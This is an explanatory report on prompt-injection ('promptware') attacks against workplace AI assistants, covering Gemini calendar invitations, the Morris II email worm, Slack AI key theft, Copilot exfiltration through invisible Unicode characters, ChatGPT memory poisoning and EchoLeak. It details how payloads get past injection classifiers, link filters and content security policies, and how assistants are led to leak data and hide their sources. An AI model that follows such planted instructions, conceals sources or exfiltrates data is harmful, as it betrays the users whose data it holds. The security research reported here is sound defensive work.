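# Promptware Attacks on AI Assistants in Workplace Software

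## How workplace assistants read content and act on it

Promptware is text, an image or audio that an attacker creates to make an application's language model act maliciously with the application's data and permissions. In workplace software it arrives as ordinary content, such as a calendar invitation, an email, a shared document or a notification, and it takes effect when an AI assistant processes that content for the victim. The attacker does not have to break into the victim's account or install a program there. Researchers have shown attacks of this general kind against commercial AI products since 2023.

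Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and Chat, has an assistant called Gemini. Microsoft's suite, which includes Outlook, Teams and Word, has Microsoft 365 Copilot. Both assistants can answer questions about the user's own work and carry out tasks. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) describes how an employee with a document open can tell Gemini to email the sales team for feedback, or can ask it from a chat window to find a time and schedule a meeting. Copilot works out who is free, prepares the invitation and lets the user confirm a time, according to Microsoft (2026). In a notice to administrators, Microsoft also announced a limited release for spring 2026 of a feature that automatically accepts or declines meetings under rules the user has set.

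### From a question to a reply

Each assistant is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model has no ongoing access to anyone's calendar, so whatever it needs for a reply has to be in its context, which is all the text it receives when it produces that reply. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any content the software has fetched.

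*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study that used calendar invitations to take control of Gemini, describes how the assistant fetches content. One model, the orchestrator, exchanges messages with the user and plans the work. Under it are agents, each responsible for one service, such as Gmail, Calendar or the Google Home system for household devices. Each agent has tools, which are functions it can call, for example to list a day's events or to create or delete an event. The study describes Gemini as it was in early 2025, though Google still called the assistant an orchestrator in September 2026.

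Suppose an employee asks, "What is on my calendar today?"

1. The question enters the orchestrator's context, after the developer's instructions and anything the employee has already said in the session.
2. The orchestrator works out that it needs the day's events and starts the calendar agent.
3. The calendar agent calls the tool that lists events.
4. The tool returns text, including the title of each event.
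5. The agent hands its output to the orchestrator, whose context now holds the event titles as well as the question.
6. The orchestrator writes a reply: three meetings, the first at ten.

A stranger's words can enter at the fourth step. The employee may have typed two of the three titles, while a supplier typed the third and sent it in an invitation. All three come back in the same list. A title like "Contract review" does nothing, but the supplier could instead write an instruction to the assistant, and it would come back in the list like any other title.

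Google built restrictions into this design. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, so the calendar agent cannot call the Google Home agent by itself. Each agent's working context also stays private, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. These rules limit what a compromised agent can do directly. But the employee asked for the event titles, so the output includes them, and a malicious title reaches the orchestrator as part of a correct answer.

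The conversation in a session serves as the assistant's short-term memory. Text that arrived with one answer is still in the context when the employee types the next message, so an injected instruction can take effect then. Gemini also has a long-term memory, which includes facts and preferences kept as "Saved Info" for later sessions. If an injected instruction gets into that store, it remains after the conversation ends, which security researchers call persistence. Nassi and colleagues also count the user's emails, files and meetings as long-term memory, since the assistant can draw on them in any session.

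Copilot's documentation emphasizes retrieval more, the step in which an assistant finds material relevant to a request and adds it to the context. According to a Microsoft training course, Copilot receives the user's prompt, adds text from files or other content it has found, which Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. It then runs security and compliance checks on the response before returning it to the app. The user does not have to choose which emails or files are added, and often will not know which ones were used until the reply cites them.

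Both companies turn this automatic gathering on by default. According to Microsoft's support pages, the feature that lets Copilot refer to emails, files, chats and meetings is on by default for users with the Copilot add-on licence. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (April 2026) presented a similar system as a way to spare users from supplying context with every query. The system searches Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat, and each source is on by default, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*. If an administrator switches a source off, Gemini stops searching it but will still read a particular file from that source when the user points to it.

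Google and Microsoft both stress that the assistant can use only what the user already has permission to see. This protects against one employee using the assistant to read another's files, but it does little against promptware. Employees have permission to see invitations addressed to them, and the permission system records who may open an item without assessing whether the assistant should follow its author's instructions. The assistant's tools also run with the employee's own access.

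### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A person who reads "cancel the three o'clock" in the title of a stranger's invitation knows that the stranger wrote it and that it carries no authority. A language model has much less information for making that judgment. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the software joins everything into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and that models follow instructions anywhere in that sequence. Developers cannot simply train models to stop doing this, because an assistant is useful only if it follows instructions in plain language.

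Developers can add labels that mark where outside content begins and ends, and train the model to give that content less authority. Both measures help. However, the labels are themselves tokens, and an outsider can type something that resembles one. The weight a label gets depends on the model's training, and no fixed rule in the software enforces it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, adds that the outcome varies between runs. A defence that held in ten trials may fail in the eleventh, and attackers can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

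These attacks are often compared to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Both work because commands and data share one channel. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent second channel. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the comparison also understates the danger. SQL injection mostly does its damage inside a database, whereas an instruction in an assistant's context can reach every service the assistant can use.

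### Injection, jailbreaking and promptware

Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks that exploit this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into an unauthorised discount at the shop's expense. Indirect prompt injection, which researchers described in 2023, hides the instructions in content that an assistant reads on a user's behalf, so the user becomes the victim. It also scales better because, as Brodt and colleagues point out, a single poisoned document can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

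Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as giving dangerous advice or producing abuse. An attacker may combine the two by hiding a jailbreak in an email, but in workplace software this is often unnecessary. Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough when the injected instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. Deleting a meeting, for example, is a normal task for a calendar assistant. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives limited protection here, since the request itself looks harmless and the only problem is who made it.

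The word "promptware" covers the whole attack, including what happens after the text has entered the context. Nassi and colleagues use it for prompts engineered to behave like malware. Brodt and colleagues, who treat prompt injection as the first of seven stages, add that promptware works by abusing the application's context, permissions and functions. They exclude conventional exploits, such as memory-corruption bugs in a program that contains a language model, because those do not work through the model. Both papers call promptware polymorphic, a term from the study of viruses, meaning that many different wordings can produce the same result. A defender therefore cannot just compile a list of bad phrases. The payload is the part of the content that contains the instructions for the assistant.

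### Why attackers use invitations

Almost any shared item can carry a payload, but calendar invitations are convenient for attackers because sending one requires only the victim's email address, and the event may appear on the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it.

Google Calendar has a setting that controls which invitations go onto a user's calendar automatically, and Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes its three options. "From everyone" adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address. "Only if the sender is known" automatically adds only invitations from people in the user's contacts or organisation, or people the user has dealt with before. The strictest option adds an event only after the user has responded to the invitation by email. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* introduced the known-senders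 option in its present form in 2022, and administrators can set the default for an organisation. According to Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of a Google notice, administrators have also been able to limit which options their users can pick since August 2026, and "From everyone" remains the initial default.

Outlook is permissive too. When an invitation arrives, it adds the meeting to the calendar as tentative, and the meeting stays there even if the user deletes the invitation, according to a Microsoft support article.

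Conventional phishing also uses calendar invitations. *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (Grossi, 2026) reports that Brown University changed its default setting for invitations to known senders in March 2026, after a global increase in calendar phishing. Unsolicited events containing links for people to click were appearing on calendars, often without an accompanying email, so they bypassed the university's mail filters. Promptware can also arrive in unsolicited events, where the assistant reads it.

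Nassi and colleagues concede that their attack depends on the user's setting, but doubt that the stricter one protects many people because they expect most users to keep the default. That is plausible, though they offer no survey. Their better argument is that the attacker may be a colleague, a former partner or an old business contact, who already counts as known. An unknown sender's invitation also still arrives as an email, which these assistants read, so the stricter setting closes only one route into the context. Google's August 2026 updates also let users block a sender, which removes the current event and stops new ones from that person (Google, 2026), but the user has to notice the problem first.

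The last advantage is that a routine question about the user's schedule is enough to bring the title into the context. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim doesn't have to act on the malicious item at all. Nassi and colleagues call theirs "1/2-click" because the victim never has to open the invitation but does have to ask the assistant about upcoming meetings or emails, which many people do several times a day.

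### What it takes to steal data

An attacker gains nothing just by getting an instruction into the context. Theft becomes possible when the assistant has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

A calendar assistant meets the first condition, access to private data, by design. Event titles alone can reveal a planned merger or a medical appointment, and the assistant can usually read mail and files as well. Invitations meet the second condition, exposure to untrusted content. The third, a way to send data out, is easier to overlook because the features that allow it may not look like ways to send data. Willison lists web requests, images that load from an outside server, and links for the user to click. In each case the web address can contain the private text, and whoever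 runs the server can read it.

Calendar events can also carry data out of a company. In a booklet on Workspace Intelligence, Google suggests asking Gemini to schedule a follow-up to the last meeting and put a summary of the discussion in the invitation. If an injected instruction triggered the same action and the attacker could see the new event, this routine feature would leak the summary outside the company.

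The theft fails if any one condition is removed. The first two are hard to give up, because an assistant is much less useful if it cannot see the user's data or read messages from outsiders. Companies have therefore worked mostly on blocking the paths through which data can leave. Willison listed seventeen reported attacks on commercial products between April 2023 and June 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the path the data had taken.

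Blocking the routes by which data can leave an account does not prevent harm inside it. To delete a meeting, an attacker needs untrusted content in the assistant's context and a tool that can change the calendar, but does not need to receive any private information. Gemini has had such tools for some time. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* covers rescheduling, renaming and cancelling events, and Nassi and colleagues used the title of an invitation to make Gemini delete an event.

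An attacker can mislead the user with no tool beyond the one that lists the events, if an event title causes the assistant to include a false statement or a fraudulent link in its answer. The employee may well trust the link more because it came from the assistant, and if they type a password into the linked page, they give it to the attacker themselves. Since September 2026, Google has described a preview card that asks for the user's approval before Gemini sends an email or schedules a meeting. An ordinary reply involves no such action, so the card would not stop a false statement or link in it.

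## 2023–2024: hidden instructions move from web pages to mail and chat

The first prompt injections targeted software that could do little more than produce text. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else, which GPT-3 followed. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" and pointed out that developers were already building products on GPT-3. Within days, strangers got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to threaten the president. This embarrassed the company, but the bot only wrote replies on Twitter.

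Willison hoped at first that model makers would offer separate inputs for instructions and data, as databases do. Four days after naming prompt injection, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no reliable defence against it. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models of the time.

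### Instructions on a web page

By 2023, companies were connecting models to search engines, documents and mail, so attackers could hide instructions in content the models read instead of typing them in directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tried it on real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and on mock applications they built.

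From a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. Researchers put instructions in a page's HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and kept the pages on their own machines so that strangers would not find them. One payload told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. In a session where a researcher played a journalist, the chatbot asked about the user's work and whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link containing that name spelled roughly backwards. The payload had not suggested any of these tactics. Other payloads made Bing Chat announce a fake gift-card prize or summarise search results wrongly.

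At the time, Bing Chat had a filter that ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues found that similar text still worked when it came from a web page, evidently because Microsoft had designed the filter to stop attacks by users. Their results with GitHub Copilot were weaker. Instructions in a code comment could change the tool's suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and shrank in larger projects.

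The researchers tested email attacks only on a mock assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models. It had tools for reading and sending mail, looking up contacts and storing notes, and every tool returned content that the researchers had prepared. A malicious email got the assistant to read the user's address book and forward the message to other people, whose own assistants might then read it. In another test, the assistant saved part of an injected instruction in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, which made the instruction take effect again. The instruction only made the assistant talk like a pirate, but a harmful one could have survived in the same way.

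Greshake and colleagues predicted that real mail assistants would be vulnerable to such worms, and that ChatGPT plugins with a memory could preserve an injection between sessions. The study did not attack the plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it presented example sessions without success rates. It gave good evidence that a web page could take control of a search chatbot, but its evidence about mail came from a simulation.

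### Morris II, a worm made of email text

A year later, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) developed the idea of a mail worm much further. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Theirs consists entirely of content that an AI assistant processes. They named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The main version depends on retrieval. The assistants they studied keep all sent and received mail in a database, with a list of numbers for each message that represents its content. To write a reply, the assistant looks for the stored messages whose numbers are most similar to those of the new email and gives them to the model as background. The worm spreads like this:

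1. The attacker emails a first victim. The message opens with harmless text and then gives instructions to the assistant.
2. The victim's assistant adds the message to its database, as it does with all mail.
3. Later, a colleague writes to the victim on a related subject. The assistant searches the database for relevant messages and finds the attacker's email among them.
4. The model drafts a reply. It answers the colleague normally, but it also copies the attacker's instructions into the draft and adds private details from the other emails it has retrieved.
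5. The reply goes out and the colleague's assistant stores it. The next related email that the colleague receives can start the process again.

The copy must still work when the next assistant reads it. Cohen and colleagues express this requirement in a formula, given here with simpler letters for the ordinary text. G is the model and ‖ joins pieces of text:

G(a ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ b) → c ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p ‖ d

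Here j is a jailbreak that gets the model to follow the rest, r is the instruction to copy the text, and m is a harmful instruction. The ordinary text around them (a, b, c and d) can change from one email to the next, and p is whatever the harmful instruction produced, such as a list of phone numbers. Because the model copies j, r and m unchanged into its output, that output can infect the next assistant.

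The model writes the text of the reply, but the mail program sets the recipient, so the stolen details go to whoever is corresponding with the victim, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam and propaganda.

To avoid releasing a real worm, the researchers tested it only on an email program they had written. The first experiment used 50 emails from one author's academic account and ran on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Retrieving more emails made the program more likely to include the malicious one, but made the model less likely to follow its instructions. When the program gave Gemini Pro 5 to 15 emails, the malicious email was among them only 5 to 10 percent of the time, but the model always copied the instructions and leaked data when it was. With 20 to 30 emails, the chance of retrieval rose to between 20 and 60 percent,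 while the model copied and leaked in 40 to 80 percent of cases. The worm then spread once in every two to five emails received. With still more emails in its context, the model followed the instructions much less often, and the worm spread about once in every ten emails received.

A revised version of the paper reports a larger test on the public archive of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The researchers took 100 emails from each of 20 employees and gave each mailbox a malicious email that began with the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Enron. With 20 emails in its context, Gemini 1.5 Flash passed on the worm and leaked data in about one in five replies. The rate was about the same when it expanded an employee's draft, but lower when it wrote an email from a subject line alone, because the subject lines didn't mention Enron and the program retrieved the worm less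 often.

When the program retrieved 70 percent of a mailbox, it included the email with the Wikipedia opening 77 percent of the time, but an email that began with general greetings only 20 percent of the time. An attacker who knows where the victims work can therefore make retrieval much more likely.

Cohen and colleagues also passed the worm along simulated chains of 20 employees to see whether the copies would deteriorate. The model copied the instructions and leaked data in over 90 percent of cases up to the eleventh step, but in only 40 to 80 percent by the twentieth. The test assumed that every assistant retrieved the malicious email, so it measures how well the text survives copying but not how fast a worm would spread. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Cohen's *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), reports 20 new victims per infected assistant within one to three days.

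Later researchers have been cautious about these results. *AgentWorm* (2026) dismisses the setting as a toy sandbox with a simplified assistant, and objects that the worm stops spreading once assistants no longer retrieve the poisoned message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, but notes that nobody had observed one in public email. It also qualifies Cohen and colleagues' "zero-click" label, because the assistant must still store the message, retrieve it and use it in new mail.

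Many users would also read a draft before sending it. Cohen and colleagues conceded that the copied instructions and leaked data were visible in the draft, and that an attacker could hide the instructions but not the data. They proposed a check that compares each draft with the retrieved emails and warns the user if they are suspiciously similar. The check caught every worm in their main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5 percent of ordinary emails, but they did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

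### Slack AI and a private key

In August 2024, researchers disclosed attacks on two assistants that companies were already using. Unlike Morris II, both attacks sent the data to the attacker.

Slack AI uses the messages in a company's Slack workspace to answer questions. It searches the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user has never joined. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the security company PromptArmor describes how it used this search to steal an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service.

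The victim has saved a key in a private Slack channel. The attacker, who needs an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel, which nobody else has to join. There they post instructions for Slack AI to answer any request for the key with a false error message and a link for logging in again, with the key itself in the link's address. When the victim asks Slack AI for the key, the search brings both the victim's note and the attacker's message into the model's context, and the model puts the key into the link as instructed. If the victim clicks the link, the key reaches the attacker's server.

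The attacker never had access to the private channel; the victim's own request retrieved the key. The victim would also have had trouble working out what had happened, because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, where the link led to a phishing page, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, so users could not rely on citations to reveal an attack.

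PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August, the day Slack AI began to include uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor had finished testing before that change, but thought it highly likely that hidden text in a PDF would also work, so an attacker would not need a Slack account. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that all members of a workspace could search public channels and that this was "intended behavior". That was true, but Slack did not explain why the assistant should act on the attacker's message.

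PromptArmor published its findings the next day, and Slack released a patch that same day. Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account could phish users for certain data under "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. This was a fair description of the attack PromptArmor had tested, since the victim had to ask about the right subject and then click. However, attackers inside a company are not unusual, and PromptArmor pointed to earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber and the games company EA.

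### Invisible characters in a Copilot link

Security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *Microsoft Copilot*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Someone outside the company could start the attack, because the payload arrived in an email or a shared document.

When the user asked Copilot about the malicious item, Copilot followed the payload's instructions to search for other emails, such as those containing login codes, without asking the user. The search brought private material unrelated to the user's request into the context, so unlike the Slack AI attack, this one did not depend on the victim asking for the secret.

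Rehberger got the material out using Unicode "tag" characters, which mirror ordinary letters and digits but are invisible in most programs. The payload told Copilot to rewrite the contents of an email in these characters and add them to the end of a web address, and it included an example to teach the model the encoding. The user saw what looked like a short, harmless link. Clicking it sent the hidden text to Rehberger's server, where he could decode it. In his demonstrations, he obtained sales figures and Slack login codes.

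An easier route had existed in 2023, when Bing Chat loaded images from outside servers automatically and could leak data without a click. Microsoft closed it after Rehberger reported it, which is why his new attack relied on a link. (EchoLeak, in 2025, again stole data from Copilot without a click.)

Microsoft was slow to see how serious the problem was. Rehberger first reported the invisible characters in January 2024, and the company closed the case as low severity a day later. The rating is understandable because invisible characters are harmless by themselves, but he had warned that they would matter as part of a longer attack. In February he sent a demonstration of the whole sequence, and Microsoft opened an internal case. By July his attack no longer worked, and he published it in August with the company's agreement. Microsoft did not tell him what it had changed. He noticed that Copilot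 no longer seemed to display links, but prompt injection still worked.

Like Rehberger, Michael Bargury studied Copilot. He presented a collection of attacks on it at the DEF CON security conference in 2024. According to Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, one of them stole data using hidden text in an email that the user had asked Copilot to summarise.

### SpAIware and ChatGPT's memory

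The Slack and Copilot attacks each relied on a link in a single answer from the assistant, and they failed if the victim ignored it. In September 2024 Rehberger published an attack on ChatGPT that could continue through every later conversation.

The attack used ChatGPT's long-term memory, which OpenAI had introduced in February and extended to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts in early September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Rehberger found that someone other than the user could add memories. A press report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* describes how he made ChatGPT store false memories that a user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat. ChatGPT used these memories in later conversations.

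Rehberger soon showed that false memories of this kind could also be used to steal data. Schneier (2024) recounts in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* that Rehberger sent OpenAI a second report a month after the first, with a working attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac, which he called SpAIware. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to view a web link that led to a malicious image. This planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and from then on it sent everything the user typed and all its replies to a server Rehberger chose. Candid.Technology explains that the app sent the data by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server, so the user did not have to click anything in those later chats.

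OpenAI already knew about image leaks of this kind. At the end of 2023 it introduced a check on whether a link or image was safe to display, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory*. But Candid.Technology reports that the check ran on the user's device and that the phone and Mac apps remained vulnerable. The memory feature made this gap much more serious. It also went further than the mock memory that Greshake and colleagues had built, in which the injected instruction came back only after the user asked for the old conversation.

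OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September, but TechSpot called the fix partial. It stopped attackers from using memories to send data out, but it does not by itself prevent a web page from planting a false memory that can distort later answers.

### The word "promptware" and the case for low risk

The word "promptware" dates from August 2024, when Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*. They used the word for inputs that jailbreak a model and turn it against the application it is supposed to serve. In one demonstration, an assistant entered an endless loop of paid calls to its model. In another, a shopping chatbot changed the shop's database, which could give the attacker an unauthorised discount.

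The shopping attack was a direct injection, but the meaning of "promptware" has since widened. Nassi and colleagues also use the word for attacks on an application's users, and they count Morris II as an example even though it appeared five months before the word did.

Nassi and colleagues also explain why industry tended to rate such attacks as low-risk. Companies assumed that an attacker would need machine-learning expertise, expensive graphics processors (GPUs) and inside access to the model. They had seen few real incidents, trusted the security of their finished products, and knew that many laboratory attacks fail against real systems. This account comes from researchers who set out to refute the industry's view, but several of the reasons had some basis at the time.

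The assumption about expertise and equipment fits an older kind of attack, in which researchers use a model's internal workings to calculate tiny changes to an image. A second version of Morris II worked this way. Cohen and colleagues altered the picture in a promotional email until LLaVA, an open model running on their own GPU server, marked the email for forwarding instead of as spam. This required a copy of the model and knowledge of the email program's code. The text version of the worm required neither, and they pointed out that attackers could find suitable jailbreaks on the internet. The payloads for Slack AI and Copilot were mostly plain English. Rehberger's encoding trick took some skill to invent, but anyone could copy it once he published it.

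Researchers had found and reported the attacks on Slack AI, Copilot and ChatGPT, and Slack saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in its product. The low number of known cases was still weak evidence that few attacks had happened, because victims would have struggled to recognise them. Slack AI could leave the attacker's message out of its citations, and the link in the Copilot attack hid the stolen text.

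Some of this work transferred poorly from the laboratory to real products. Injections into GitHub Copilot lost much of their effect in larger projects, and Morris II was never tested against a commercial assistant's defences. After August 2024, it was much harder to make this objection about data theft, because attacks had worked on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot while both were on sale. But neither PromptArmor nor Rehberger published a success rate, so a company could not tell from their demonstrations how often a real attempt would succeed.

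## January–June 2025: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025 Aim Security, an Israeli company that sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft about an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required an outsider to send only one email. When the victim later asked Copilot about an ordinary office matter, Copilot's answer could send private data to the outsider's server as soon as it appeared on the screen. Unlike the Copilot attack that Rehberger published in 2024, this one did not require the victim to ask about the attacker's email or document, or to click a link.

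Aim named the attack EchoLeak. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot worked internally, looking for an equivalent of the "zero-click" attacks that take over mobile phones.

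Aim, which discovered the flaw, gives the fullest account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Later analysts rely on it heavily. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study for a symposium of the AI association AAAI, used only public material and did not reproduce the attack. Microsoft accepted that the flaw was real, but most of the technical detail below relies on Aim's account.

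### An email written for a human reader

Copilot already had an injection classifier, a model that tries to recognise malicious instructions before the assistant acts on them. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the employee who received the email and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Office emails often ask people to fill in a form or send figures, so a classifier that blocked every email containing instructions would be useless. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train a classifier on.

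The attack then depended, as with Morris II, on the email being retrieved into the assistant's context. An email about one subject would match only a few of the questions an employee might ask. Ravia describes two ways to improve the odds. An attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one long email that the search software splits into separately indexed pieces. He calls these methods "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for adding retrieved material to a model's context.

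Aim sent one long email with sections disguised as guides to common office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. Each section repeated the same instructions. An employee who asked Copilot about taking leave could therefore bring the attacker's text into Copilot's context along with the company's real policy.

The researchers had also considered a subtler method, in which small spelling changes would scatter copies of the text across the search index while leaving them readable to the model. They tried it on an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. They could not tune this method to Copilot because they did not know which embedding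 model it used. Copilot still retrieved the simpler email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

Once the email was in the context, its instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address, so the attacker did not have to know in advance what the victim had. According to Ravia, anything in the context could leak, including the whole conversation, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names.

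This also limited what the attacker could steal. Reddy and Gujral write that the email could coerce Copilot into accessing internal files, but in Ravia's account the victim's own question brings the files into the context, and the email only affects what Copilot does with them. Rehberger's payload had gone further by telling Copilot to search for more emails.

### How an image carried the data out

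Copilot writes its replies in Markdown, a notation that marks formatting with ordinary punctuation. To make a link, the model writes the visible words in square brackets, followed by the address in round brackets. An exclamation mark in front turns the link into an image. The app then converts this text into a formatted reply.

As in the 2024 attacks on Slack AI and Copilot, a link's address could carry stolen text to the attacker's server. Microsoft had anticipated this and built link redaction, a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies before the user saw them. The filter caught the usual form of link but missed Markdown's reference style, in which the sentence contains only a label and the address appears elsewhere. This gave Aim a working attack that needed one click.

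The filter also missed reference-style images, which required no click because a browser requests images automatically when it displays a page. The request itself delivers the data, so the attacker does not need to supply a real picture. Rehberger had used automatic image loading against Bing Chat in April 2023. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* reports that Microsoft's fix that June appeared to rely partly on a content security policy.

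A content security policy is a website's list of the sources from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content. The browser blocks such content from any other source, and the wording of an email cannot change that. Copilot's web page had such a policy, which stopped the browser from requesting an image directly from the attacker's server.

However, the policy permitted many other sources. It had more than two dozen entries, mostly for Microsoft services, compared with four Bing addresses in the policy that Rehberger found in Bing Chat. Several entries covered every address under a given name. One of these covered SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company websites, including any site that an attacker set up there. Aim found a SharePoint function that would fetch content from an outside server on a visitor's behalf. This got the data out, but the victim first had to accept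 an invitation to the attacker's site.

Microsoft Teams offered a way around that condition. When someone posts a link in Teams, the app can show a preview with a picture. A Microsoft server fetches the picture from the outside website and passes it to the user. In June 2025, a developer doing ordinary work noticed that Teams was replacing the addresses of images with addresses at this preview service (tmbull, 2025, *Unable to load images in Link Unfurling Card*). SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* quotes a Microsoft employee's reply that the service retrieves and stores outside images.

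Aim used an image address that began with the name of the Teams service, followed by the attacker's address and the stolen text. The policy permitted Teams, so the browser sent the request. Microsoft's server then sent the stolen text to the attacker's server. The policy could not prevent this because it controls which servers the browser contacts, but not what those servers do afterwards.

Willison (2025) describes the Teams address as an open redirect, an address that sends the browser on to another site. But Ravia says that a redirect would not have worked for an image, and that the Teams address had the same effect as the SharePoint function, in which the server makes the outside request itself. Positive Security's *MS Teams* had already shown that Microsoft's servers generate Teams previews, and that a related part of the service did not filter the addresses it fetched.

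The email also included a request that its "recipient" not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral point out that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image or link.

### What "zero-click" means here

The attack worked only if the victim asked Copilot a question close enough to the email's subjects for Copilot to retrieve the email. The victim did not have to open the email, click on anything or approve any action. According to SC Media, the victim in Aim's demonstration video asks about a subject that the email mentions. Reddy and Gujral also assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally.

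Some coverage obscured the user's part in the attack. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning the user's emails in the background and then following the hidden instructions, as if the email's arrival were enough. The Hacker News (2025) includes the user's question to Copilot as a step in the attack. The Cloud Security Alliance also mentions the question when it contrasts EchoLeak with Reprompt, a later Copilot attack that required the user to click but not to type a prompt. EchoLeak would be a "1/2-click" attack by the standard that Nassi and colleagues apply to their calendar attack.

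The attack works only if the victim asks Copilot a question, but this offers little protection to a company whose staff use Copilot every day. It does limit the attacker, who cannot choose when the theft happens and can get only what the victim's conversation has brought into the context.

Aim Security called EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on an AI agent. That claim needs some qualification, because the Bing Chat attack had also leaked data through images without a click. In its question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, Aim argues that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious item or severely restricted what could leak. EchoLeak had neither limitation. Its advance was to combine automatically loaded images with retrieval, which brought the attacker's email into a conversation about something else.

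PromptArmor and Rehberger had already extracted data from commercial products in 2024, before EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless make the broader claim that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until EchoLeak and that there had been no confirmed breaches. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers rather than a confirmed breach, though it was more serious than the earlier demonstrations.

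### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what he considered the central fault, in which instructions from an untrusted source cause a large language model (LLM) to use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. An outside sender has no permission to read a company's files, but Aim's email exploited Copilot's access to them. Ravia compared this to a low-privilege program using a more privileged one to reach files it could not open itself.

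He argues that a precise name helps people build specific defences. Programmers developed a specific protection against "stack overflows", for example, after distinguishing them from other errors in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Willison, however, saw no new pattern and no need for a new term, since language models have never been able to take the source of their text into account.

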